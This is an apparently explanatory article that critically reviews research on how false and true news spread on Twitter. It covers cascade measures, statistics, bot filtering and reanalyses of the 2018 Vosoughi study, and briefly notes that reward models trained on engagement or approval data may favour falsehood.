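# Novelty and emotion in the spread of false news, and what they imply for AI systems trained on engagement or approval

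## How researchers define false news and measure its spread

False news is a claim that someone has checked and found to be false. Researchers who study its spread ask whether people share false stories more than true ones and, if so, why. In the best-known study, *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 chains of reposts on Twitter (now X) and concluded that falsehood travelled farther and faster than truth. They suggested novelty and emotional reactions as likely reasons. Later researchers have questioned both the size of the difference and the reasons for it. The question also matters for AI because companies train some AI systems on records of what people click, share and like. If false stories get more clicks and shares than true ones, a system trained to increase clicks and shares may learn to favour falsehood.

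### False news, rumours and cascades

Vosoughi and colleagues use "news" broadly, for any story or claim with an assertion in it, whoever makes it. An urban legend counts, and so does a photograph with a wrong caption. True news is a claim that a checker has confirmed. Most of what people post is never checked, so it counts as neither true nor false news, and this limits every comparison between the two.

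The researchers avoid the phrase "fake news". Politicians had begun using it for any outlet that did not support them, so in the researchers' view it had "lost all connection to the actual veracity" of a report. The phrase also implies deliberate deceit, but someone who reposts a bogus cancer cure in good faith is still spreading false news, and a fact-checker's verdict on the cure does not show that person's motives.

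Some researchers use source-level labels, which count an item as misinformation if its publisher has a poor reputation for accuracy, without checking the item itself. This takes little work even for millions of links, but it misclassifies accurate reports from unreliable outlets and false reports from reliable ones. Vosoughi and colleagues rejected this approach because conservative and liberal Americans trust different outlets. They also found no correlation in their data between the public's trust in an outlet and the proportion of its checked stories that were true.

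A rumour is a claim that spreads from person to person, whether true or false. A cascade is one original post and the unbroken chain of reposts that follows from it. One rumour can have many cascades. If ten people each post a claim independently and nobody reposts it, the rumour has ten cascades of one user each. If two people independently post a different claim and 100 other users repost each post, that rumour has two cascades of 101 users each. Which rumour spread more depends on whether researchers count cascades or users.

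### Measuring a cascade

Suppose Ana posts a claim. Ben, Carl and Dina repost it from her, Eva and Finn repost it from Ben, and Gus reposts it from Eva.

```
Ana
├── Ben
│   ├── Eva
│   │   └── Gus
│   └── Finn
├── Carl
└── Dina
```

The size of a cascade is the number of users in it, which here is seven. Its depth is the largest number of steps from the original post to any user, which here is the three steps from Ana to Gus. Its maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth. This cascade has one user at depth 0, three at depth 1, two at depth 2 and one at depth 3, so its maximum breadth is three.

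Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of users. For a cascade of n users, with dᵢⱼ the number of steps on the shortest path between users i and j, the formula is

v = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Seven users make 21 pairs. Ana is one step from three of the others, two steps from two and three steps from one, which adds up to 10. The distances over all 21 pairs add up to 46, and 46/21 is about 2.19. (The double sum in the formula counts every pair twice, and so does n(n − 1).) The same seven users could have produced very different figures:

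| Seven users arranged as | Size | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broadcast: six people repost directly from Ana | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1.71 |
| The cascade drawn above | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2.19 |
| One chain: each person reposts from the one before | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2.67 |

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, introduced this use of the measure to distinguish broadcasts from person-to-person contagion. They argued that depth alone misleads, because a huge broadcast with a single long chain of reposts is deep but not viral in the ordinary sense. A pure broadcast scores close to 2 however large it grows, while a cascade that branches over many generations scores higher as it gets bigger. They acknowledge that the measure can also mislead, because two broadcasts joined by one long path score high too.

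Depth, breadth and structural virality depend on who reposted from whom, which researchers usually don't know. Twitter credits every repost to the original poster, so in the raw data every cascade looks like a broadcast. Vosoughi and colleagues inferred the missing links from lists of followers. If Ana posts a claim, Eva reposts it, and Gus, who follows Eva but not Ana, reposts it later, they infer that Gus got it from Eva. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, object that people also repost from accounts they do not follow. They rebuilt 28,062 of the cascades from the 2018 study under other assumptions, giving weight to how recently a possible source had posted and how many followers that source had. For cascades of more than about 100 users, the overlap between the old links and the new ones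 was below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depth, breadth and structural virality all changed with the assumptions. Size did not, because it needs only a count of users, which makes it the safest of the four measures.

These measures describe a finished cascade, while infectiousness, μ, is the average number of reposts that each share directly produces. One post leads on average to μ reposts, those lead to μ² more, and so on. As long as μ is below 1, the expected size of the cascade is therefore 1 + μ + μ² + …, or 1/(1 − μ). When μ is close to 1, a small difference in people's readiness to share makes a large difference in size. The expected size is 2 users at μ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95.

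### Comparing thousands of cascades

Averages describe cascades badly because nearly all cascades are tiny and a few are enormous. Goel and colleagues reported that over 99 per cent end within a single generation. Researchers therefore plot the whole distribution, usually as a complementary cumulative distribution function. The horizontal axis gives a value, such as cascade size, and the height of the curve gives the fraction of cascades that exceed it. Where the curve for false news lies above the curve for true news, a larger fraction of false cascades exceeded that size. Both axes are commonly logarithmic, so the few very large cascades take up much of the plot. Vosoughi and colleagues had 82,605 false cascades and 24,409 true ones, so at a height of 0.01 per cent their false curve is based on about eight cascades and their true curve on two or three.

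The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest vertical gap between two such curves. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Vosoughi and colleagues reported a D of 0.134 for cascade size. In their data, 31,858 false cascades (38.6 per cent) and 6,149 true cascades (25.2 per cent) had at least one repost. That difference of 13.4 percentage points equals D, so the widest gap between the curves is at the extreme left, between posts that nobody reposted and posts that somebody did. D does not measure how much larger the largest false cascades were.

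A P value measures only how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide if both groups came from the same distribution. For large samples of n and m cascades, a gap passes the usual 5 per cent test when D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). With the 2018 numbers, that threshold is roughly 0.01, so a difference of one percentage point is significant. With 100 cascades in each group, the threshold would be 0.19, and the gap of 0.134 would fail. Vosoughi and colleagues also compared the millions of users who spread false and true stories, and found that those who spread false news were "significantly" less likely to have verified accounts. The D was 0.004, a gap of less than half a percentage point. In samples this large, significance mostly rules out chance, and readers need D or the raw percentages to judge whether the difference matters.

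The formula also treats every cascade as independent, but cascades of the same rumour are related. The 2018 data contained only 1,699 false and 490 true rumours. A test that counted each rumour once would have a threshold of about 0.07, seven times as high.

### What an explanation has to show

If false stories do spread more than true ones, novelty and emotion are two possible explanations. Novelty is how far a message differs from what its reader has already seen. Emotion includes surprise, a reader's reaction to a message that conflicts with what they expected. For either explanation to hold, false stories must be more novel or provoke more emotion than true ones, and that difference must make people share them more. Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false rumours were more novel and that people were more likely to repost novel information, but they said they could not claim that novelty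 causes reposts.

Even solid evidence that false stories are more surprising, and that people share surprising stories more, would not show that surprise explains why false news spreads further, because the combined effect may be far too small. Suppose 60 per cent of false stories and 50 per cent of true ones are surprising, and people share a surprising story 20 per cent more often than an unsurprising one. The average false story would then be shared only about 2 per cent more often than the average true one (1.12 divided by 1.10). If the real gap were 50 per cent, surprise would account for almost none of it.

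A third factor may explain both why false stories tend to be more novel and why novel stories are shared more. For example, political stories could be more novel than others and more often false, but people might share them because they are political. To show that novelty accounts for the gap in sharing between true and false stories, a researcher would have to compare true and false stories that are equally novel and see whether the gap closes. An experiment that varies how novel the same story is to different readers could establish that novelty affects sharing, but the researcher would still have to work out how much of the gap novelty explains.

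### What researchers knew before 2018

The main earlier comparison of true and false rumours, *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014), found instead that true rumours spread further once posted. Most of the team worked at Facebook. They started from 4,761 rumours on Snopes, a fact-checking site (Vosoughi and colleagues give the number as about 4,000), and searched Facebook for comments from July and August 2013 that linked to a Snopes article under a shared photo. This gave them 16,672 cascades with 62.5 million shares. False rumours made up 62 per cent of the cascades and true ones 9 per cent, with the rest mixed or undetermined. But each upload of a true rumour drew 163 shares on average, compared with 108 for a false one.

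The reliability of those averages depends on the sampling. A photo could enter the data only if someone replied with a Snopes link, which happened to roughly three copies in a thousand. By the researchers' formula, a photo with ten copies had about a 3 per cent chance of being detected, while one with 10,000 copies was almost certain to be. Commenters also linked to Snopes somewhat more often under false rumours. Adamic, Friggeri and colleagues (2014) called the sample "heavily biased" for these reasons in *The strange truth about fiction*, a summary for general readers. The team corrected for the bias by estimating how many small cascades they had missed. The cascades they observed averaged some 3,700 shares, so the figures of 163 and 108 must come from that estimate.

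The true and false cascades also differed in who started them. Facebook pages, which can have very large followings, started 63 per cent of the true cascades and 49 per cent of the false ones. The kind of story mattered at least as much as the verdict on its truth. Doctored or misdescribed photos averaged 61 shares per upload, while chain letters and motivational images averaged more than 250.

Vosoughi and colleagues called these results important but not definitive, citing the smaller sample, the early date, and the fact that more shares need not mean deeper, broader or faster spread. The sample-size objection is only half right, since the Facebook study had fewer cascades but about fourteen times as many shares. The date is a better objection, because two months in 2013 cannot represent the years that followed. The Facebook averages do not settle the questions of depth and speed, but shares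 per upload is nearly the same as cascade size, and the two studies' findings on size conflict.

*The spreading of misinformation online* (Del Vicario, Bessi and colleagues, 2016) compared five years of posts from 32 Facebook pages about conspiracy theories and 35 about science. The largest cascade, or chain of shares, reached 2,422 users for conspiracy posts and 952 for science posts. Much of the sharing of both kinds happened within hours. Larger cascades lasted longer for conspiracy posts but not for science posts. Most reposts passed between people who already liked the same kind of page.

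The researchers sorted posts by the page that published them, not by whether they were true, although the title could easily suggest otherwise. They wrote that they were looking at whether a claim could be verified, not at its quality. Vosoughi and colleagues point out that a conspiracy story may be true and a science story false, and that the two genres differ in style in ways that could affect sharing. The study is good evidence about two audiences, but it cannot show whether falsehood helps a story spread.

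### Human reactions as training data

The shares that these researchers counted can also be used to train AI systems. A share is an engagement signal, meaning a record of what someone did with content. Clicks, comments and time spent on a page are others. An approval signal is a judgement that content is good, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. Engagement doesn't always indicate approval, since people may share a story because it appals them. Developers who train on either signal often build a reward model, which predicts the engagement or approval that content would get, and use its scores to train another model. If people in the data shared false stories more than true ones, or preferred false answers, a reward model that accurately predicts their behaviour will score those stories and answers higher.

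## The 2018 Twitter study: how far and how fast false stories travelled

Vosoughi and two colleagues, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), could search Twitter's entire archive, back to the first tweet in 2006. Twitter supplied the data and funded the study, but the researchers say it had no control over the outcome.

### How the researchers built the sample

The study classified rumours using fact-checkers' verdicts. A program collected the archived investigations of six websites (Snopes, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, TruthOrFiction, Hoax-Slayer and the urban legends pages of About.com) and converted each verdict to a five-point scale, on which 1 and 2 counted as false, 3 as mixed, and 4 and 5 as true. When two sites had investigated the same rumour, their verdicts matched 95 to 98 per cent of the time, and no site rated a rumour true that another rated false.

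The researchers then looked for these rumours on Twitter. People often answer a dubious tweet with a link to a fact-check, and the archive held about 500,000 English-language tweets with links to the six sites. The researchers kept those that replied directly to another tweet, and treated the tweet being answered as a possible copy of the rumour. They dropped any original tweet that itself linked to a fact-checking site, because they wanted claims that were still in dispute. About 158,000 cascades remained.

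Some replies linked to a fact-check about something else, so software scored how closely each fact-check's headline matched the text of the tweet, including any text inside an image. The researchers discarded pairs that scored below 0.5, accepted those above 0.9 and read the ones in between. This step removed 10,331 cascades. They then searched the archive for every other English-language tweet with the same image, link or text, even if nobody had replied to it with a fact-check, and collected all the reposts. Finally, they removed accounts flagged by a bot detector from the data.

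The 2018 study collected 126,301 cascades, in which about 3 million people posted or reposted more than 4.5 million times. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, reused the data and counted 82,605 false, 24,409 true and 19,287 mixed cascades, all from only 2,448 distinct rumours. The abstract of the 2018 paper calls the cascades "stories", and many news reports copied the word. MIT Sloan's press statement, *False news spreads widely and easily* (2018), correctly calls them "cascades" and adds that they were about "contested" news. The researchers searched the period from 2006 to 2017, the dates given in the abstract, but the cascades they found date from October 2008 to December 2016.

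The average false rumour had 49 cascades and the average true rumour had 50, so people started true rumours on Twitter about as often as false ones. Any advantage false rumours had in these data therefore came from reposts.

### Typical cascades and the largest ones

In the study's most quoted result on size, the top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. The upper limit is more than twice the size of the largest false cascade in the supplement, which has 46,895 users, compared with 1,649 for the largest true one.

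Robinson Meyer compared two stories about Donald Trump in *The Grim Conclusions of the Largest-Ever Study of Fake News* (2018), an article for The Atlantic. About 1,300 people shared a largely true story that Trump had lent his plane to a sick child. Roughly 38,000 shared a false story that Trump's cousin had used his own obituary to beg people not to vote for Trump. Some of the biggest falsehoods were less hostile. Vosoughi told the Associated Press that one of the three that travelled farthest and fastest was about a Muslim guard who was a hero of the 2015 Paris attacks, and another claimed that *The Simpsons* had predicted a Trump presidency in 2000.

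Stories like these are very rare. The top 1 per cent is about 826 false cascades. When DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, prepared the same data for their own analysis, they had to set aside 84,221 cascades, two-thirds of the total, because nobody had reposted the original tweet. How much bigger false cascades look therefore depends on the summary:

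| Users per cascade | False | True | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 43 | 8 | 5 |
| Largest | 46,895 | 1,649 | 28 |

A few very large cascades dominate the arithmetic mean of cascade size. The geometric mean gives them much less weight because it averages the logarithms of the sizes and converts the result back. The supplement reports its averages in logarithms, and they imply that the geometric mean size was about 34 per cent larger for false cascades than for true ones. This difference is probably the source of the Associated Press's figure that false information reached 35 per cent more people on average, which appeared in a report that Talking Points Memo carried in 2018 as *Study: 'Fake News' Sped Through Twitter Six Times 'Farther, Faster' Than Truth*.

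All four rows are correct, but they answer different questions. The geometric mean, or the chance of getting any repost at all, shows whether an ordinary false tweet will do better than an ordinary true one. The arithmetic mean is a better guide to the total number of people who pass on falsehoods, and it depends more on the few hundred largest cascades than on the tens of thousands that barely spread.

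### How fast they spread

The "six times" in that headline measures speed, not distance. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people (roughly 60 hours compared with 10) and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. False stories reached a depth of 19 nearly ten times faster than true ones reached a depth of 10.

The researchers calculated these times by averaging only the cascades that reached a given size or depth. Since the largest true cascade had 1,649 users, the figure of 60 hours can come only from true cascades that ended with between 1,500 and 1,649. Their number isn't in the supplement, but there can't have been many. The comparison at depth 10 has the same weakness. According to the main text, the truth never went deeper than 10, but a table in the supplement lists a maximum depth of 12 for true cascades and 24 for false ones. Depth is also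 less reliable than size, because the researchers had to infer who reposted from whom.

The speed figures compare exceptionally successful false stories with a handful of exceptionally successful true ones. They do not mean that an ordinary false tweet spreads six times as fast as an ordinary true one. Pröllochs and colleagues calculated that false cascades lasted longer, averaging 150 hours from the first tweet to the last repost, compared with 72 hours for true ones.

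### Political news

Politics was the largest topic, with about 44,000 cascades, and false political stories spread more than any other kind of false story. They reached 20,000 people nearly three times faster than other false stories reached 10,000. The counts in the supplement also allow a comparison of true and false stories within politics and outside it:

| | Cascades | Reposted at least once | Geometric mean size | Largest |
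|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, political | 27,600 | 63% | 3.5 | 46,895 |
| True, political | 9,520 | 37% | 2.0 | 1,649 |
| False, other topics | 55,005 | 26% | 1.6 | 35,016 |
| True, other topics | 14,889 | 18% | 1.3 | 1,647 |

True political stories were more likely to be reposted than false stories on other subjects. False stories were more likely to be reposted than true ones, by 26 percentage points in politics and 9 on other subjects. Politics does not explain the overall gap between false and true stories, because political stories made up a larger share of the true cascades (39 per cent) than of the false ones (33 per cent).

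Vosoughi and colleagues write that falsehood beat the truth "in all categories of information". The tables they cite for this divide true cascades only into political and non-political, but divide false cascades into all seven topics. Among the false cascades, terrorism and war came second to politics, with a geometric mean of 2.4 users, and the other five topics had means between 1.4 and 1.7.

### What "70 per cent more likely" means

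False and true tweets might come from different kinds of account, and an account with a million followers will get more reposts whatever it posts. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a repost from several factors at once:

log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁F + β₂u₁ + β₃u₂ + β₄u₃ + β₅u₄ + β₆u₅

Here p is the probability of a repost, and F is 1 if the rumour is false and 0 otherwise. The five u terms are the original poster's number of followers, number of accounts followed, account age, activity level, and whether Twitter had verified the account. Each β is the estimated effect of one factor with the others held constant. The estimate for falsehood was 0.535. Because the left side of the equation is a logarithm, this multiplies the odds of a repost by e^0.535, or 1.71, which the paper reports as "70% more likely to be retweeted".

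That is a ratio of odds, which is close to a ratio of probabilities only when reposts are rare. If a true tweet has a 1 per cent chance of a repost, the model gives a similar false tweet a 1.7 per cent chance, which is 70 per cent more. If the true tweet's chance is 20 per cent, the false tweet's is 30 per cent, or half as much again. If the true tweet's chance is 50 per cent, the false tweet's is 63 per cent, about a quarter more. Reposts were not rare in this model, because the log-likelihood the researchers report, a measure of fit, is possible only if at least 17 per cent of the observations ended in a repost. At that rate, false tweets were at most about 60 per cent more likely to be reposted than similar true ones.

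It is less clear what the observations were. The researchers used 3,724,197 "impressions", which they define only as occasions when someone could have retweeted a rumour. That number is within 0.1 per cent of the number of participants in the true and false cascades, counting people once for each cascade they joined. Each observation is therefore probably one person's tweet or repost, and the outcome is whether anyone reposted it. If so, a cascade of 40,000 users contributes 40,000 observations and a tweet that nobody reposted contributes one, so this figure too comes largely from the biggest cascades. About 95 per cent of the observations would come from false cascades.

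The model also leaves out the topic, the year, the wording of the tweet and whether it had a picture. If false rumours more often came with a striking photograph, for example, its effect would appear in the model as an effect of falsehood. Account verification was a stronger factor than falsehood, and was associated with about four times the odds of a repost.

### The people who spread false news

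The researchers also compared everyone who took part in true and false cascades. People who spread false news had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts, were less active and had joined Twitter more recently. The distributions overlapped heavily, with gaps (D) between 0.05 and 0.14. The researchers argue that all these differences should have helped true news spread, so falsehood spread farther "despite these differences, not because of them". They therefore ruled out network structure as an explanation and turned to novelty and emotion.

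The argument is weaker than it looks because the comparison includes everyone in a cascade. A cascade that stays among the direct followers of one well-known account may consist mostly of well-connected people, while one that spreads much farther will include thousands of ordinary users with small followings. The lower follower counts in false cascades could therefore be a result of their wide spread rather than an obstacle to it. The regression avoids this problem by using only the account that started each cascade.

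But neither analysis measures who the followers are. A thousand followers who share an interest and follow one another may pass on a rumour far more readily than a thousand with nothing in common. If false rumours more often start in such groups, network structure could still explain part of their success. The study shows that false stories did not owe their success to being posted by bigger accounts, which is a narrower conclusion than the researchers drew.

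A small group of prolific accounts could not have produced the result alone. About 94 per cent of the accounts that started a cascade started only one. The most prolific account started 4,717 false cascades, about 6 per cent of all false cascades, and the top ten started 12 per cent. The top ten for true cascades started 9 per cent.

### Allowing for related cascades

The researchers clustered standard errors by rumour, so that their estimates of the uncertainty in each average allowed for similarities between cascades of the same rumour. They report that this made their estimates less precise but did not change the direction or significance of any result.

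With the clustered standard errors in the paper's tables, the 34 per cent advantage in typical size has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 70 per cent. False cascades were very probably larger, but how much larger is uncertain. For structural virality, the difference between true and false cascades is about the same as its standard error and could easily be chance. Within politics, the interval for the size of false cascades relative to true ones runs from 4 per cent smaller to more than three times as large, because the average for true cascades is so uncertain. The paper reports overwhelming significance for these differences, but that significance comes from Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which do not account for related cascades.

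Clustering corrects only the margin of error. It does not correct for any bias in the selection of the 2,448 rumours, which depends on what fact-checkers chose to investigate.

### Removing bots

In 2018 many people suspected that automated accounts were responsible for the spread of false news. The main analysis excluded every account that scored 0.5 or more on BotOrNot, a program that uses over 1,000 features to estimate how likely an account is to be a bot. The program flagged 14 per cent of the accounts in false cascades and 10 per cent of those in true ones. The researchers then put the bots back, tried lower thresholds, and repeated the analysis with a second detector, designed to find spammers. The last column of the table shows how much larger false cascades were than true ones, measured by geometric mean size.

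| Accounts removed | False cascades reposted | True cascades reposted | Size advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 32% | 49% |
| 13% (BotOrNot, 0.5) | 39% | 25% | 34% |
| 11% (second detector) | 37% | 21% | 38% |
| 27% (BotOrNot, 0.4) | 26% | 21% | 9% |
| 54% (BotOrNot, 0.3) | 26% | 19% | 5% |

The first three rows support the paper's conclusion that humans were mainly responsible for the difference. Bots made both true and false cascades bigger and widened the gap somewhat, but a clear gap remained without them. The gap also remained when the researchers excluded every cascade started by a bot, along with any human reposts in it.

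In the last two rows, the advantage of false cascades in typical size falls from 34 per cent to 9 and then 5, and neither of these lower figures differs reliably from zero when errors are clustered by rumour. This is awkward for the claim by Vosoughi and colleagues that all their findings still hold at the lower thresholds, although false cascades do remain ahead. Only the very largest false cascades keep a large lead. Even after more than half the accounts are removed, the largest false cascade has 35,139 users, against 1,053 for the largest true one.

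This suggests that much of the ordinary advantage of false news came from the flagged accounts, whether people or bots ran them. It does not show that bots were responsible, because a threshold that flags 54 per cent of accounts must catch many people, perhaps including very active or repetitive users that the software misclassifies as bots.

Deleting a bot from the data also does not undo its influence. If a thousand people repost a rumour after seeing it from a bot, their reposts stay in the data. The political scientist David Lazer, who wrote a commentary on the study, told the Associated Press that the detectors might have missed many bots and partly automated accounts. Another political scientist, Dave Karpf, pointed out to Meyer that bots could have made little difference over ten years and still have been important around the 2016 election. Vosoughi agreed that the team had not studied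 changes over time.

### The second sample

Finally, the researchers checked whether the result held only for rumours that fact-checkers had picked. They searched about 3 million English-language tweets from June to December 2016 with a program that detects spreading stories, and stopped when it had found 300 stories. They threw out 131 that weren't rumours or that one of the six fact-checking sites had already covered. That left 169 rumours with 13,240 cascades, 7,979 of them false and 5,261 true. Three students, who did not know about one another, investigated each rumour on the web, and all three agreed on 90 per cent of them.

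The researchers call the second sample's results "nearly identical" to those of the main sample, which is fair for ordinary cascades. Among the rumours on which all three students agreed, 30 per cent of false cascades got at least one repost, compared with 16 per cent of true ones. That gap of 14 percentage points is close to the 13 in the main sample. The typical false cascade was about 25 per cent larger than the typical true one. This difference is more than five times its clustered standard error, so the second sample is stronger evidence on this point than the first, despite having far fewer rumours.

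The second sample provides much less evidence about the largest cascades. Its biggest false cascade had 1,565 users and its biggest true one 128, and none of either kind went deeper than 8. False stories again had the longer tail, but no cascade approached the 46,895 users seen in the main data. The two speed comparisons could not be repeated because no true cascade came near 1,500 users or a depth of 10.

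The check makes it unlikely that the gap in ordinary reposts exists only among stories that fact-checkers chose. But the students' rumours came from seven months dominated by an American election, and a program selected them because they were already spreading. Like the main sample, they leave out most of the accurate news that people share without dispute.

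## Whether false stories spread in a different pattern or are simply passed on more often

Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false cascades were larger, deeper, broader and structurally more viral than true ones. But these measures depend on one another. For example, a cascade of five users cannot be ten reposts deep or a hundred users wide. Johan Ugander, who studies the spread of information at Stanford University, notes in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news* that a story can reach many people only by spreading broadly, deeply or both. If false cascades are larger for any reason, they will also tend to be deeper and broader, so the findings about shape may only repeat the finding about size.

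The answer affects what kind of explanation to look for. If false stories moved through long chains of friends while true ones went out in broadcasts, researchers would need to explain who passes each kind to whom. If people simply pass false stories on more often, the cause could be anything that makes a story more tempting to share, including novelty and emotion.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

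Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the 2018 data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* to separate the shape of cascades from their size. According to Orozco Camacho's slides on the paper, they matched each true cascade with a randomly chosen false cascade that had the same number of users, and dropped any cascade without a match. They then compared the depth, breadth and structural virality of the two groups. The differences nearly disappeared, so a true story and a false one that had each reached 100 people would be hard to tell apart by the shape of their cascades.

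This result would mean little if matching cascades by size removed every difference in shape, so Juul and Ugander also matched a second set of Twitter cascades. Goel and colleagues had found that petitions in this set spread in deeper and more viral cascades than videos, images and news stories. Those differences persisted among cascades of equal size. *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*, a study of spreading models, also notes that cascades of similar size take very diverse shapes.

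False cascades are still larger than true ones in the unmatched data. The researchers matched cascades by size, which removes this difference, so that they could compare shape alone. Jonas Juul accepts that false news spreads farther, faster, deeper and more broadly. In the slides of a talk, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, he attributes the differences in speed, depth and breadth to the difference in size.

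The comparison excludes every false cascade with more than 1,649 users because no true cascade was that large. The excluded cascades account for much of the total spread of false news.

Very small cascades of the same size, however, cannot differ in shape. A cascade with one user has no structure, and one with two users can take only one form. By the counts of DeVerna and colleagues, at least 77 per cent of the cascades in the 2018 data had one or two users. Only 6,149 true cascades had any repost at all, and fewer still must have had the three or more users needed for a difference in shape to appear.

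### How infectiousness can change size without changing shape

A simple model shows why two kinds of story might differ greatly in size but not in shape. Suppose the number of direct reposts from each share follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the infectiousness. This is a natural choice when many people see a post and each has a small, independent chance of reposting it. The probability of exactly k reposts is then e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!.

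Mathematicians call this a branching process. If μ is below 1, every cascade eventually dies out, the average size is 1/(1 − μ), and the probability that a cascade ends with exactly n users is

P(n) = e^(−μn) (μn)^(n−1) / n!

The table compares two values of μ. They are illustrations, not estimates from Twitter.

| | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 2 | 6.7 |
| Chance of at least one repost | 39% | 57% |
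| Chance of exactly 100 users | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Proportion of three-user cascades that are chains | 67% | 67% |

Infectiousness is 70 per cent higher in the right-hand column than in the left. The average cascade is more than three times as large and a cascade of exactly 100 users is about 40 million times as likely, but the bottom row is the same in both columns.

To see why, take one particular tree of n users, in which the first user gets k₁ direct reposts, the second gets k₂, and so on. Multiplying the Poisson probabilities for all the users gives the probability of that tree:

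e^(−μn) μ^(n−1) / (k₁! k₂! … kₙ!)

The power of μ is n − 1 because everyone except the original poster made exactly one repost. Dividing by P(n) gives the probability of this tree among cascades of the same size:

n! / (n^(n−1) k₁! k₂! … kₙ!)

The infectiousness cancels out. With three users, only two trees are possible. In a chain, the first two users get one repost each, which gives a probability of 6/9, or two-thirds. In a broadcast, the first user gets both reposts, which gives 6/18, or one-third. A more infectious story produces 100-user cascades far more often, but the shape of any one of them provides no further information about how infectious the story was.

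Juul makes the same argument with a standard model of epidemics, in which people infect others until they recover. After the first case, any outbreak of four people involves exactly three infections and four recoveries. Infectiousness affects how likely those events are, but the shape of the tree depends only on their order.

Juul and Ugander also simulated sets of 30,000 cascades with this epidemic model and with the independent cascade model, in which each person has a single chance to pass something on to each contact. Infectiousness did not affect the shapes of equal-sized cascades within either model, but the shapes differed between the models. In the epidemic model, half of all three-person outbreaks are chains, compared with two-thirds in the Poisson example. Comparing cascades of equal size can therefore show that two things spread by different rules, as it did for petitions and videos.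 The same comparison showed no such difference between true and false news, and they concluded that the two probably spread by similar rules and differ mainly in infectiousness.

A story can be more infectious without being more appealing. Infectiousness (μ) is the number of people who see each share multiplied by the chance that each of them reposts it. If 500 people see each share and 0.1 per cent repost it, μ is 0.5. It rises to 0.85 if 0.17 per cent repost it, or if the chance stays at 0.1 per cent and 850 people see each share. Novelty and emotion most directly explain a difference in the chance of a repost. A difference in audience size could have other causes, such as who follows the people who share false stories.

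The model is also much too simple for Twitter. Setting μ to 0.49 for false cascades and 0.29 for true ones matches the share of each that had at least one repost in the 2018 data. But the model then predicts average sizes of 2.0 and 1.4 users, while the real averages were 43 and 8. No single value of μ fits either group, because some stories are far more infectious than others and some accounts have millions of followers.

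When accounts have different numbers of followers, infectiousness no longer cancels out exactly, because the probability of a tree also depends on how many followers saw the post and did nothing, which varies widely among trees of the same size. Larger cascades are also not always deeper. In simulations on networks, *An “opinion reproduction number” for infodemics in a bounded-confidence content-spreading process* (2024) found that content barely infectious enough to spread widely could produce longer trees than content people accepted more readily, even though it had fewer shares in total. The result for true and false news is mathematically possible, but the evidence for it has to come from the data.

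### How far the inferred trees can be trusted

Those data include the trees that Vosoughi and colleagues inferred from lists of followers and that DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt under other assumptions. (The two titles already mentioned for their work belong to versions of a single paper.)

Their method gives each earlier user in a cascade a probability of being the source of a repost:

p = γ × (probability based on followers) + (1 − γ) × (probability based on recency)

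Suppose Gus, from the example in the first section, could have seen the claim only from Ana or Eva. Ana has 9,000 followers and posted it 100 seconds before he did. Eva has 1,000 followers and reposted it 10 seconds before he did. If only followers count, the probability that Ana is the source is 0.9. If only recency counts, and the weight falls with the square of the time elapsed, it is 0.01. Linking Gus to Ana puts him at depth 1, and linking him to Eva puts him at depth 3. The method links him to Ana 68 per cent of the time with γ at 0.75, but only 23 per cent of the time with γ at 0.25.

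The researchers used nine combinations of settings and generated 100 versions of each of the 28,062 cascades with three or more users. For large cascades, the overlap with the 2018 trees was less than 0.2, which means that fewer than a third of the links were the same. Versions made with identical settings differed from one another by a similar amount. Settings that favoured recent posts made cascades deeper, narrower and more viral.

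The team then compared the distributions of depth, maximum breadth and structural virality across all ten methods, their own nine and the original. Of the 135 comparisons, 122 showed a statistically significant difference. With 28,062 cascades, even a gap of less than two percentage points between two curves is significant, so that count is less damaging than it sounds. The low overlap between trees is better evidence that nobody knows what the large cascades looked like.

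These results weaken the 2018 claims about depth, breadth and structural virality, and about how quickly stories reached a given depth. They don't affect the claims about size or the percentages of cascades that had any repost. They also don't show that any claim about shape was wrong, because all 135 comparisons were between methods of reconstructing trees and none was between true and false news. False cascades might be deeper under every method simply because they are larger. DeVerna and colleagues do not present their own trees as more accurate, since there is no record of the real ones to check them against.

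Even a platform's internal data would not always settle where a repost came from. If someone sees a friend's repost, opens the original post and shares it from there, either could count as the source. The assumption that people repost only from accounts they follow has also become less realistic. DeVerna and colleagues write that at least half of the posts in the "For You" feed on X now come from accounts the user does not follow. This is a stronger objection to using the method on today's cascades than on those from 2016 and earlier.

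The uncertainty also affects Juul and Ugander's conclusion, because they used the same inferred trees. If many links are wrong, the errors could hide a real difference between true and false cascades.

One reanalysis suggests that some difference remains. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, studied the 2018 data repost by repost instead of cascade by cascade. They found that false rumours' advantage in attracting further reposts grew with depth and shrank as the rumour aged. In response to Juul and Ugander, they repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for every cascade size, and the pattern held.

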